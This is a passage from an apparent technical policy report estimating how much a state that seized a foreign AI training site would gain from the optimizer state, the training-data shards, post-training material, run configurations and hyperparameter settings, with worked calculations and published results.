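where c lies between 2.6 and 2.9. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this gives between 0.9 and 1.1 million steps, and the team did plan 1.1 million. The match is no surprise, because the range for c comes from these same models. With another company's model, the host state would have to guess both the rule and the constant.

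One learning rate does not show the schedule it belongs to, and the site's configuration files would contain most of these settings anyway.

### What changes with Muon and DiLoCo

Some recent models use Adam for only a small part of their weights. DeepSeek trained the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) mainly with Muon, an optimizer that keeps a running average of the gradient for each weight matrix but no average of its square. The running average and the copy of the weights take 8 bytes per parameter if both are stored in 32 bits, compared with 12 for Adam. A state that seized such a run would still get the weights from the optimizer, but no v for most of the model. DeepSeek kept AdamW for the embeddings (the numbers that represent each token), the layer that predicts the next token, and some small scaling weights.

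DiLoCo has two levels of optimizer state. The moments at each site reflect only the batches processed there. The outer optimizer, which merges the sites' changes, usually keeps its own running average that reaches much further back. If the sites merge every 500 steps and the outer average has a decay setting of 0.9, its window is 10 merges, or 5,000 steps. In Decoupled DiLoCo, only the central program needs this average, so a state that seized an ordinary site might not get it. A state that seized the machines running the central program would get both the average and the shared weights.

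### Resuming without the state

When training continues, new gradients soon replace the old moment estimates. With β₂ at 0.95, they account for 99% of v after 90 steps. A state that had the complete weights but had lost the moments could run those 90 steps with the learning rate at zero, which would rebuild the moments without changing the weights. This would require text similar to the owner's and, at the scale of DeepSeek-V3, at most 0.04% of the run's computation. A state with only some of the layers could not do this, because computing gradients requires the whole model. The old moments would hardly help such a state either, because the gradients would be different once it had replaced the missing layers.

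The risk is in the first few updates if the engineers skip this precaution. With the averages and the step counter both reset, the correction makes m̂ equal to g and √v̂ equal to the size of g. Every weight then moves by the full learning rate, including those whose gradient is mostly noise. In an established run with β₁ = 0.9, a weight whose gradient was pure noise would typically move by only

√((1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)) ≈ 0.23

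times the learning rate. The first step after a reset is more than four times as large.

The error can be larger if the program clears the averages but keeps the old step count, because the correction then has no effect. The first update is (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) times the learning rate. With β₁ = 0.9, this factor is 3.2 when β₂ = 0.999 but only 0.45 when β₂ = 0.95. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) examines this case in a method that removes weights during training and later restores some with empty averages. It gives the oversized updates as a plausible reason for the brief rises in loss that follow. The loss recovers as the averages fill.

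Engineers can limit the damage from losing the optimizer state by warming up, or starting with a very low learning rate and raising it gradually. The K2 team did this with its largest model, of about 375 billion parameters. After 7 trillion tokens, the team discarded the optimizer state, kept the weights, and raised the learning rate back to its peak over 1,000 steps. The loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps before the reset and 1.10 over the first 100 steps after it. It fell to 1.01 by step 50,000 and 0.98 at the end of the phase.

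The team had changed the training data at the same time, so the reset cannot account for all of the 0.22 rise in loss. After another 8 trillion tokens, the loss was still 0.10 higher than before the break, even though the model had presumably improved, which suggests that the new data were harder to predict. The reset, the warm-up and the model's unfamiliarity with the new data together then account for at most about 0.12 of the rise.

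The 1,000 warm-up steps used 34 billion tokens, or 0.2% of pretraining, and the model was still learning during them. In a 90-day run, 0.2% is about five hours. The same model lost more to ordinary instability. In one case, the team went back 4,217 steps after a sudden jump in the loss. Discarding the optimizer state did not make the run less stable in the long term either. The team went back to an earlier checkpoint 13.8 times per 100,000 steps before the break and 4.6 times after it, although the new data may have helped.

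More direct comparisons come from work on continued pretraining, in which developers train an existing model on further data. In *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024), researchers took a model trained on 8 trillion tokens and trained it on another 300 billion. Loading the old optimizer state instead of starting with a new one made a negligible difference to the model's final accuracy. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the losses with and without the old state differed at first but were similar after 40 billion tokens. At that study's batch size, this is about 18,000 steps, far more than the optimizer's averages need to refill, so the early difference may have had lasting effects on the path of training. The models in that study had no more than 10 billion parameters.

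The choice of learning rate can also raise the loss after a restart. Gupta, Thérien and Ibrahim (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, found that warming up the learning rate again made a 410-million-parameter model temporarily worse on both old and new data, although it did better on the new data in the long run. *Reuse, Don't Retrain* recommends starting from the rate at which the earlier training ended. A host state could read that rate from the optimizer file, and knowing it might save the state more work than having the terabytes of averages.

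Some faults do more harm than missing AdamW moments and are harder to notice. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim (2026) multiplied certain weight matrices in a 124-million-parameter model by a factor and divided their partners by the same factor, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The loss was almost the same when training resumed, but the final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.78 higher than the control's. Rebalancing the matrices reduced the gap to within 0.02. Kim describes importing a checkpoint without AdamW's moments as a common workflow.

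Developers sometimes discard moments on purpose. *Scalable Parameter and Memory Efficient Pretraining for LLM* (2025) describes periodically resetting AdamW's momentum to zero as a way to improve training. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* tests periodically resetting moments stored at low precision, which can stop changing because each new contribution is too small to register.

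A controlled test on a frontier model is missing. A developer would resume the same checkpoint three times on the same batches: with the old moments, with empty moments and a warm-up, and with empty moments and no warm-up. It would measure how many tokens each reset run needed to catch up with the first, and how often its loss jumped. If the run with a warm-up caught up within 1,000 steps, having the old moments would save well under 1% of a large run. The test would cost little for a company already training such a model. Outsiders can rarely run it, because developers who publish weights seldom publish the optimizer state with them.

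### Using the squared gradients for other purposes

The second moment estimate might also show which weights matter most. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which for each weight is roughly the squared gradient averaged over many examples. A high value means a small change to the weight would change the model's predictions a lot. Kingma and Ba described the estimate as an approximation of Fisher information but did not test it as a measure of importance.

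Fisher information squares each example's gradient and then averages, whereas Adam averages the gradients over the batch and then squares. If the examples' gradients were independent noise around zero, multiplying Adam's figure by the batch size would give the same result on average. Real gradients only partly fit this description, so how well the shortcut works has to be tested.

Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, tried it in six settings and compared it with ordinary Fisher information and with simple methods that use neither. In pruning, which removes weights to make a model smaller, the estimated harm from removing weight i is

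θᵢ² · Fᵢ / 2

where Fᵢ is its Fisher information. Li and colleagues removed 75% of the weights of an image-recognition network. Using v worked slightly less well than using Fisher information and much better than removing weights at random. They also merged eight versions of a language model by averaging their weights, giving more influence to whichever version had the higher Fisher information for each weight. Here v worked considerably better than the ordinary calculation, which they attributed to the instability of merging and not to any general advantage.

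These results probably overstate how useful v would be from a large seized run. The models were small, and the shortcut worked best with β₂ = 0.999, whereas DeepSeek and the K2 team used 0.95. In an experiment on learning new image categories without forgetting old ones, accuracy was 76.0% with Fisher information, 75.3% with v at β₂ = 0.999 and 72.8% with v at 0.95. The lower setting averages over fewer batches, so its estimate is noisier.

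Having v would also save little compute. Li and colleagues needed about eight hours to compute Fisher information for the merging experiment and less than a tenth of a second to load v. But they say computing it usually takes about as much compute as training on a few hundred or a few thousand examples, and a single step of DeepSeek-V3's training used 15,360. A state with the complete model and suitable text could therefore calculate Fisher information itself with very little compute. Merging requires other models with the same architecture and usually the same starting point, which a foreign state is unlikely to have unless it seized them too. Pruning might help a state with few chips to run the model. Layers trained with Muon would have no v to use.

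### Why the averages say little about single documents

Gradients depend on the text that produced them, but the moments retain little of any one sequence, which would make it hard for a host state to recover training documents from them. In a batch of 15,360 sequences, each sequence contributes 1/15,360 of the average gradient. The latest batch makes up a tenth of m, so one sequence in it makes up about one part in 150,000, and its influence then halves roughly every seven steps. For v, the optimizer squares the gradient after averaging it, which also removes the sign and mixes the contributions of different sequences.

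The state could more easily check whether the owner had recently trained on a text that the state already had. It could compute the text's gradient and see whether that gradient resembled m more closely than the gradients of similar texts did. This would require weights from nearly the same step as m, and would work at best for texts from the last few dozen batches.

Very rare tokens may leave a clearer trace. In a model with separate input embeddings, the gradient for a token's embedding is zero whenever the token is absent from the batch. If the token last appeared k steps ago, its entries in m have since shrunk by a factor of 0.9ᵏ and those in v by 0.95ᵏ. A state could compare the two to estimate when a rare token, such as a character from a script the owner seldom used, last appeared. Most tokens occur in every batch and so leave no such trace. DeepSeek-V3 had a vocabulary of about 128,000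 and 63 million tokens per batch, so the average token appeared nearly 500 times at each step.

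## What the training data shows about how it was chosen

A site's shard of the training data contains the documents themselves, whereas the optimizer's averages retain almost nothing of any one document. A host state that found the shard could read what the owner had trained the model on, estimate the proportions of different kinds of text, and train its own model on the same documents. If the owner had streamed the data to the site instead of storing it there, the state would have little beyond the batches the state itself had recorded.

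### A data shard on disk

Before a run starts, software converts every document into a list of token numbers. Megatron, a training library from the chip maker Nvidia, stores these lists in one large file, with a small index file for finding each document. According to a blog tutorial, *Megaton-LM Training Large Models Practical Guide 1* (2025), Megatron then writes more files that reflect the shuffled order of the documents and the number of samples to train on. During training, it uses these files to assemble sequences of equal length. A long document may continue into the next sequence, and several short ones may share a sequence, which engineers call packing.

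To read the text, the state needs the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens and numbers them. Developers have released the tokenisers of many models, and a site needs a copy anyway if it tests the model on written questions during training.

The documents may not be labelled by source. Code, scientific papers and encyclopaedia articles are easy to recognise without labels, but two collections of filtered web pages look much more alike. To tell them apart, the state would have to train a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort documents.

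The proportions in which the datasets were mixed may also be missing from the data files. NVIDIA's documentation page *core.datasets.blended_dataset* describes a program that takes a list of datasets and a separate list of weights, and draws from each dataset in proportion to its weight. A site could therefore hold equal amounts of code and web text but train on ten times as much web text as code.

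### How a small sample discloses the mixture

The data mixture is the set of proportions in which different kinds of text enter training. If a state examines n documents drawn at random and a fraction p of them are code, the standard error of its estimate (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

s = √(p · (1 − p) / n)

For a sample of a million documents and a share of 10%, s is 0.0003, or 0.03 percentage points. A source that supplied 0.04% of the documents would appear in it about 400 times, give or take 20. The formula does not depend on the size of the whole dataset, so a million documents work as well for 15 trillion tokens as for 15 billion. If eight sites split a dataset as large as DeepSeek-V3's equally, each would hold 1.85 trillion tokens, over a thousand times what this estimate requires.

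The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, has published enough data to try this out. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two sizes of language model, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The released data includes the cleaned pool of text, the final training mixture and a small sample for experiments that need little compute. The table gives each source's share of the tokens. The last column gives the source's tokens in the final mixture divided by its tokens in the pool.

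| Source | Cleaned pool (9.3 trillion) | Final mixture (5.9 trillion) | Small sample (157 billion) | Average number of uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% | 76.9% | 0.6 |
| Scientific PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 12.6% | 0.8 |
| Code | 1.5% | 6.9% | 7.1% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.7 |

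A state that found the pool but not the weights would conclude that 1.5% of the training text was code, when the model had trained on more than four times that share. The small sample comes much closer, but its share of scientific PDFs is still a percentage point too low. With over 2 million PDFs in the sample, chance would produce a far smaller error, so the difference probably comes from how the team built the sample. A real shard could have similar flaws.

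The state can also misjudge the mixture by counting documents. PDFs made up about 2% of the distinct documents in the final mixture but 13.6% of the tokens, because they were nearly seven times as long as the average web page. Counting equal-length sequences instead avoids this error.

Errors in sorting can easily be larger than errors due to chance. Take a classifier that recognises 90% of the code and mistakes 2% of everything else for code. With a true share of 10%, it would report

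0.9 · 10% + 0.02 · 90% = 10.8%

The error of 0.8 points is 27 times the standard error, and a larger sample would not reduce it. The state would have to check some documents by hand and correct for the classifier's mistakes.

If the owner sorts the data by source before dividing it among sites, each site's shard is no longer a random sample of the whole dataset. One site might hold only code, and a state that seized it would learn nothing from its shard about the other sources. Training usually works better on shuffled data, so sorting would likely make training less effective unless the sites exchanged data during the run.

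The mixture may also change during training. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens. For the first 15 trillion, the mixture favoured variety, and about 49% of the tokens came from filtered and synthetic web text. That share then fell to about 38% as the team gave more weight to text it considered high in quality. A state that seized a site at 10 trillion tokens might find no evidence of the later mixture. If it found the data for the whole run but not the order, it would calculate an average web share of about 46%, which matches neither phase.

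Repetition of pages is harder to detect than the proportions of the data mix. Ettinger and colleagues used the best web pages up to seven times and discarded the worst. If the copies of a page used seven times were scattered at random over eight sites, a given site would have only a 21% chance of holding at least two of them. With millions of such pages, the state could still tell that the owner had repeated some, and roughly which kind.

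### What the shard leaves out

A shard contains the text the owner kept, but not the rejected text, the programs that rejected it, or the experiments behind the decisions. For Olmo 3, the team began with 252.6 billion web documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Simple rules on things such as length, language and spam removed 84.6% of them. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates reduced the remaining 38.8 billion to 9.7 billion. The team sorted these by 24 topics and 20 quality levels, and about 3.15 billion distinct pages, or 1.2% of the original number, entered the final mixture.

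The host state could recover some of the missing information because Common Crawl is public. It would remove duplicates from the archive, find the shard's documents there and train a classifier to distinguish them from the rest. Some of the rest would be pages the owner had also kept, which the state would wrongly label as rejected. If the state held an eighth of the kept pages, these errors would affect only about 1% of the other pages in the full archive and do little harm. The proportion would be higher after duplicates were removed, and the state would have to allow for it. The classifier might make choices similar to the owner's on similar pages, but it would combine the effects of several filters and would not show which of them had helped.

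The quality classifier for Olmo 3 was trained with collections of explanations and chatbot conversations as its examples of good text. Someone who knew this could train a new version for another language or subject, but if they had only the pages that were kept, they would have to guess what the examples were.

The tests that led to the mixture are missing too. The team trained small models of 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each, varied the mixture, and fitted a statistical model to predict how any other mixture would perform. It trained about five models for every kind of data, so 24 topics required about 120. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, all 120 would take 6.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 0.006% of what pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took. The search went through several rounds, but even ten of this size would take only about 0.06%.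 Knowing the final mixture therefore saves a competent state little computation on the search, but it saves more staff time, because someone has to collect the sources, clean them and build reliable tests before the search can begin.

The state could also train on the shard without working out how its data was chosen. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites earlier research in which repeating a dataset gave diminishing returns after about four passes. Four passes over the shard's 1.85 trillion tokens make 7.4 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for dividing computation between model size and data, that is enough to train a model of 370 billion parameters using 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Below that scale, the state would hardly need the rest of the dataset.

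### How much computing better data saves

Researchers have used small experiments to choose training data for several years. In 2023, DoReMi used a small model to set the data mixture for a larger one. In 2024, DataComp-LM (DCLM) provided a public pool of 240 trillion tokens on which researchers could compare filters. Its own filtered dataset, DCLM-Baseline, kept about 1% of the original text and became a standard comparison for later work.

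*Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites tests in which Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each, using different datasets but the same amount of computation. The average score on ten tasks was 60.1 with Nvidia's own high-quality web data, 57.0 with DCLM and 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. This 7-point spread was larger than the gain from the architecture change that the paper was testing.

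Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) estimate the saving directly in *FLUX*. A 3-billion-parameter model needed 39 billion tokens of their data to match the overall score of one trained on DCLM, which they count as 34.4% less computation. This is a compute multiplier of 1.5. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, their model scored 32.1% with 60 billion tokens and the DCLM model scored 32.0%. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the comparison is weak evidence about strong models. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports a lead of 1.8 points over DCLM after 200 billion tokens. In both cases, the developers tested their own product.

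Some of the largest gains come from synthetic text, which another model writes or rewrites. When Nvidia trained a partly trained 30-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens, adding legal questions and summaries raised its average score on a set of legal tests from 64.6 to 74.7. Questions derived from encyclopaedia articles raised the score on a test of factual knowledge from 40.2 to 50.2. In another experiment, questions modelled on the training portions of public benchmarks raised the score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9, but average mathematics scores barely changed. Practice on similar questions probably explains part of such gains. A state with the shard could use the finished synthetic text immediately, without the prompts or the model that produced it. In this case the state could also have downloaded the text, because Nvidia released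 the datasets.

Filtering matters less as computation grows, according to Mohri and colleagues. They drew samples from DCLM's raw pool, applied five existing filters and trained models of various sizes, often passing over the same text many times. The unfiltered text gave the worst results when computation was low, but the best when models had at least 330 million parameters and enough training. Even adding documents whose words had been shuffled eventually improved the larger models.

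They project that the full pool would overtake one of the filtered versions at about 10³⁰ operations, a thousand times the threshold in Forethought's draft treaty. The projection could be far off, because it rests on samples of at most 10 billion tokens. A state planning a run of 10²⁵ operations would still want a good filter.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filters that remove a particular subject, by contrast, became more effective with scale. In its largest models, removing individual tokens on medical topics reduced medical ability as much as cutting training computation more than 7,000-fold. If an owner removes dangerous knowledge this way, a state that trains on the shard will get a model with the same gap.

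### Whether gains on small models last

Most of these results come from models far smaller than those at the frontier. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well small models predict which dataset will train a better large one. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, using 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and up to 100 billion tokens. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better billion-parameter model. At 150 million parameters, which took about 2% of the computation, it did in roughly 80% of cases. Methods that extrapolated from several sizes did no better for the same computation.

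Choosing wrongly one time in five is tolerable when the two datasets are nearly equal, but the errors could add up over many decisions. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) proposes training the small models with a very low learning rate so that they rank datasets more reliably, and tests this on 23 ways of preparing data. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that the effects of data mostly carried over from small models to large ones, but that models about 370 times smaller than the target tended to predict poorly. The small models used to choose Olmo 3's mixture were about a thousand times smaller than the largest model. Ettinger and colleagues also tested the web mixture on models with a billion parameters, where it improved performance on most tasks and slightly reduced it on 13 of 54.

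The captured mixture has one advantage over the state's own small experiments, because the owner was confident enough in it to use it for a full training run. But owners face the same limits and rarely test a second mixture at full scale. The comparisons above all use public datasets, so they don't show how much better a frontier company's private data is than the best public data.

### Post-training data, environments and graders

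Much of the material for post-training is expensive to make. Lawyers, doctors and programmers write tasks and example answers, or judge a model's answers. For reinforcement learning, developers also build simulated workspaces, called environments, where a model can perform tasks such as editing a program or searching through files. A grader then scores each attempt. The grader may be an ordinary program that runs tests or another model trained to judge answers.

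These materials keep their value when the owner's model becomes outdated. A set of tasks with a reliable grader can train any model that reads the same kind of input, whatever its architecture. A state would still need to start with a reasonably capable model, because reinforcement learning has no successes to reinforce if the model fails every attempt.

What developers pay for such work gives a rough idea of how much a state would save by seizing the data. Mercor, an American company that hires experts to produce training data, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of a financial document reported by the news site The Information. About 91% of the revenue came from companies that build general-purpose models, and about two-thirds of the total went to the experts. Mercor therefore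 sold these companies roughly $560 million of data and related services in six months, about seven times the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4. Any one customer would have bought only a fraction of this, and a training site might hold only a fraction of what that customer bought.

A site used only for pretraining would normally lack the private tasks and graders, but it might have similar, less expensive material, because developers now train models on questions and worked solutions before post-training begins. About 14% of the last 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's main training were instructions and step-by-step reasoning, nearly all of it synthetic. Nvidia included such text in both phases of pretraining for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*.

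Even a site that does reinforcement learning may not hold the graders. A million attempts of 10,000 tokens each come to 40 gigabytes, which the site could send to graders in the owner's country in under three minutes over a 2-gigabit-per-second link. This works well when a grader only has to score finished answers. An environment that has to respond after every action would be much slower if it ran in another country, so the owner would have more reason to install it on site. If the site held only the tasks and scores, the state could still train a grader to imitate the original, though it would be less accurate.

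### The breach at Mercor

Mercor confirmed in April 2026 that it had been breached through LiteLLM, widely used software into which hackers had inserted malicious code. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as customers. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to 4 terabytes, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Reports that the hackers had also obtained customers' datasets and details of secret projects were unconfirmed.

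The Next Web (2026) wrote that the Mercor breach might have exposed rules for selecting data, instructions for labelling it and training strategies. It argued that a competitor could replicate a dataset more easily than a training method. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI continued its projects and investigated. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reported that at least seven lawsuits followed, mainly over contractors' personal information.

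Meta's reaction suggests that it took the possible loss seriously, although it may also have wanted to limit its legal risk. Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that by July Mercor's revenue had grown and the company was negotiating a $20 billion valuation, so most customers evidently kept buying. No public evidence shows that a competitor built a better model with the stolen material, so the case is stronger evidence that such data is sensitive than that it is useful to a thief.

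### What outsiders can infer without a seizure

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the data needed for frontier models is public. The exception they give is expert labelling, which they call the most expensive data and the hardest to obtain. They want to persuade middle-sized countries that they could build such models together, so they have reason to present the obstacles as manageable. But Olmo 3 and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* support their claim for pretraining data, because a state can download trillions of tokens along with an account of how the developers chose them.

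It can also learn something about the data of companies that publish less. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which begins with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. At every merge, the winning pair w must have been at least as common as any other pair x:

Σ αᵢ · cᵢ(w) ≥ Σ αᵢ · cᵢ(x), summed over the kinds of text i

Here αᵢ is the unknown share of one kind of text, and cᵢ is how often a pair occurs in it, which an outsider can estimate from public examples. The tokeniser's ordered list of merges gives tens of thousands of these inequalities, which together narrow down the shares. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses this method to estimate that 39% of the text behind GPT-4o's tokeniser was not in English, and that about 60% of the text behind the tokenisers of GPT-3.5 and Claude was code. These estimates describe the text used to build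 the tokeniser, which may differ from the text used to train the model, and they are much less detailed than what a shard would reveal.

A model's output provides more direct evidence. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes a test on two 1.3-billion-parameter models whose training mixtures were known. The researchers started each model with one random token, had it generate 2,048 texts, and sorted these with classifiers trained on the original sources. The estimated proportions were close to the real ones for most sources. The standard error for a 10% share is about 0.7 percentage points with this sample, and generating more texts to reduce it takes little compute. The method suits models that have had only pretraining, because a finished assistant has also learned a particular way of answering, which would probably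 distort the result.

A state with a complete set of weights can look for substitutes for the training data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a model's weights from before and after further training to select matching documents from a large public collection. On a task of classifying news articles, a model trained on their selection was 80% accurate, compared with 65% for randomly chosen text and 88% for the original data. For a model trained on web documents, the selection reduced perplexity from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the original data. The substitutes therefore gave about two-thirds of the original data's improvement in the first test and three-quarters in the second. Both tests involved further training on a fairly narrow body of text. Reconstructing a pretraining mixture of trillions of tokens would be much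 harder, and a host state with only some of the layers couldn't compute the gradients that the method needs.

### A trial that would measure the shard's value

Researchers could test how useful a shard is by having one team rebuild a mixture that another team has kept secret. The rebuilding team would receive a random 1% of the tokenised data and the tokeniser, but no source labels, settings or filters. It could use any public text. A control team would assemble the best mixture it could without the shard, in the same number of weeks. All three teams would then train identical models on their own mixtures, using the same amount of computation.

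If A is the score with the original mixture, B the score with the rebuilt one and C the control team's score, the share of the owner's advantage that the shard recovered is

R = (B − C) / (A − C)

If the original mixture scored 60.1 and the control 57.0, as in Nvidia's comparison with DCLM, a rebuilt mixture that scored 59.2 would have recovered 71% of the original's advantage. Magnusson and colleagues found that repeated runs could differ by 2 points on individual tasks, so each team would need to do several runs and average the scores across many tasks. Nine runs, each training a billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, would take 5.4 × 10²¹ operations, about 0.5% of the compute used to pretrain Olmo 3's largest model.

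The organisers should repeat the trial with larger models, since the best mixture at a billion parameters may not be the best at a hundred billion. They should also let the rebuilding team train directly on a larger shard. If that worked much better than rebuilding the mixture, the state would be gaining mainly from the text itself rather than from what it reveals about the owner's methods. The original mixture would have to come from a company that keeps its training data private, because the control team could look up Olmo 3's.

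## What settings, run logs and infrastructure code save

A state that has training data still has to choose how to train on it and make thousands of chips work together. At a seized site, configuration files would contain the owner's choices for one run, and logs would record how that run went. Developers publish many of their settings, so the configuration files may add little to what the state could look up. Infrastructure code, the software that operates the machines, can be much more useful if it keeps the chips busy, but mainly to someone with the same kind of hardware.

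### Learning-rate schedules

Most schedules begin with a warmup of W steps up to the peak learning rate. In a cosine schedule, the rate then falls along half a cosine wave. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives the formula as

η(t) = η_min + ½ · (η_max − η_min) · (1 + cos(π · (t − W)/(T − W)))

where T is the total number of steps. Because T is in the formula, the owner has to fix the length of the run by the end of the warmup, as *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) points out. A state with the log could therefore work out T. Suppose that the warmup took 2,000 steps, the peak was 3 × 10⁻⁴ and the minimum is 3 × 10⁻⁵. If the rate at step 100,000 is 2.325 × 10⁻⁴, it has fallen a quarter of the way, which happens a third of the way along the curve. The owner planned 296,000 steps.

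The main alternative is the warmup-stable-decay schedule, which *MiniCPM* (2024) introduced under that name:

η(t) = η_max · t/W, for t < W

η(t) = η_max, for W ≤ t < S

η(t) = η_max · f(t − S), for S ≤ t ≤ T

Here S is the step at which the decay begins, and f is a function that falls from 1 towards zero. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, call this schedule the industry standard for large runs. The owner can start the decay at any step, so a log from the stable phase shows only a constant rate. The state would need the configuration file to learn the planned length, and even the file would not help if the owner had not yet chosen one.

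The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* contains a complete schedule, which combines a long stable phase with a cosine decay.

| Tokens processed | Learning rate | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| First 2,000 steps | Rises from 0 to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | The batch grows from 3,072 sequences to 15,360 over the first 469 billion tokens |
| Up to 10 trillion | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | |
| 10 to 14.3 trillion | Falls to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | Predicting a second token ahead counts for a third as much in the loss |
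| Next 333 billion | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | The program stops adjusting how it spreads work over parts of the model |
| Last 167 billion | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ | |

A state that seized such a run after 6 trillion tokens would know from the file that 8.8 trillion remained. DeepSeek needed 180,000 hours of chip time per trillion tokens and had 2,048 chips, so it would have needed about 32 more days to finish. The file might also list the two phases that followed pretraining, of 1,000 steps each, which lengthened the text the model could handle from 4,000 tokens to 128,000. Together they used about 126 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining total.

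The point where the learning rate starts to decay may also indicate when the owner brings in its best data. Zhou and colleagues call the use of higher-quality data in the decay phase a key feature of the schedule. In their experiment, they trained on 500 billion tokens at a constant rate, then on 100 billion from a separate, better collection while the rate fell to a tenth of that value. This clue can mislead, because DeepSeek's published settings do not tie any change of data to the 10-trillion-token mark.

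A model taken from the stable phase has not reached its best performance, because much of the improvement comes during the decay. *IMU-1* (2026) reports a loss of 3.188 for a small model without decay and 3.125 with a decay lasting 20% of training, which matches the result with a cosine schedule. With a 10% decay, the loss was 3.234, worse than with none, so differences of this size may be partly noise. A state with complete weights and a working site could run the decay itself. After 6 trillion tokens, a decay making up 20% of the total would take another 1.5 trillion, or five and a half days at DeepSeek's speed.

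The state could choose the shape of that decay without the owner's file. *WSM* (2025) compares several shapes on a model that had already trained on 7 trillion tokens, and the best was 1 − √u, where u is the share of the decay completed. But the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) found conflicting results about whether the shape matters. An owner that had settled the question at full scale would have an answer that is missing from the public literature.

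### How much a badly chosen setting costs

Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose and the model does not learn, such as the learning rate and batch size. Testing many values on a full-sized model costs too much, so developers test them on small models and fit a formula that predicts the best values for a large one.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, fitted what they call the Step Law:

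η = 1.79 · N^(−0.713) · D^0.307

B = 0.58 · D^0.571

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, η the best peak learning rate and B the best batch size in tokens. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the best learning rate by 39%, and doubling the data raises it by 24%. For a model with a billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the formulas give a learning rate of 0.0016 and a batch size of 1.1 million tokens.

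To test this, the team trained 120 models of that size with different combinations of learning rate and batch size. It then compared the loss at the settings each formula gives with the lowest loss of the 120. The other formulas came from OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepSeek and a group led by Tomer Porian. The last column below is an estimate that assumes loss is inversely proportional to the 0.05th power of computation, so doubling the computation lowers loss by 3.4%.

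| Formula | Loss above the best found | Extra computation needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Step Law | 0.09% | 2% |
| Porian | 0.37% | 8% |
| Microsoft | 0.93% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 0.93% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 0.95% | 21% |

*On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) reports a similar figure for a good prediction. Training with the predicted learning rate took 2% more computation than training with the true best rate, and making the prediction took less than a fifth of the computation of a full-size search.

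On a billion-dollar run, a captured learning rate and batch size would therefore save about $20 million compared with the best formula here, which a competent state would use, and $170 million compared with the worst. The comparison may also make the older formulas look worse than they are, because developers fitted most of them to schedules that end at a tenth of the peak learning rate, whereas Li and colleagues let the rate fall to a fixed 10⁻⁵. They also found that small deviations from the best settings hardly change the loss, so a state that got close to those settings would gain little from the owner's exact numbers.

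A public formula is less certain to get the state near the best settings for a frontier model. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, over 600 times as many as the largest model used to derive the Step Law. For DeepSeek-V3's size and data, the Step Law formulas give a peak learning rate of 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 19 million tokens. DeepSeek used three times that learning rate and more than three times that batch size. Nobody has published a test of which choice is better.

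Extrapolating the Step Law in the other direction, to smaller models, has already failed. In *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026) did 935 training runs, mostly on models with 0.25 to 2 million parameters. The best learning rates still followed a formula of the same kind, but the rates the Step Law predicted were typically four times too high. A similar error above a billion parameters would be expensive to discover.

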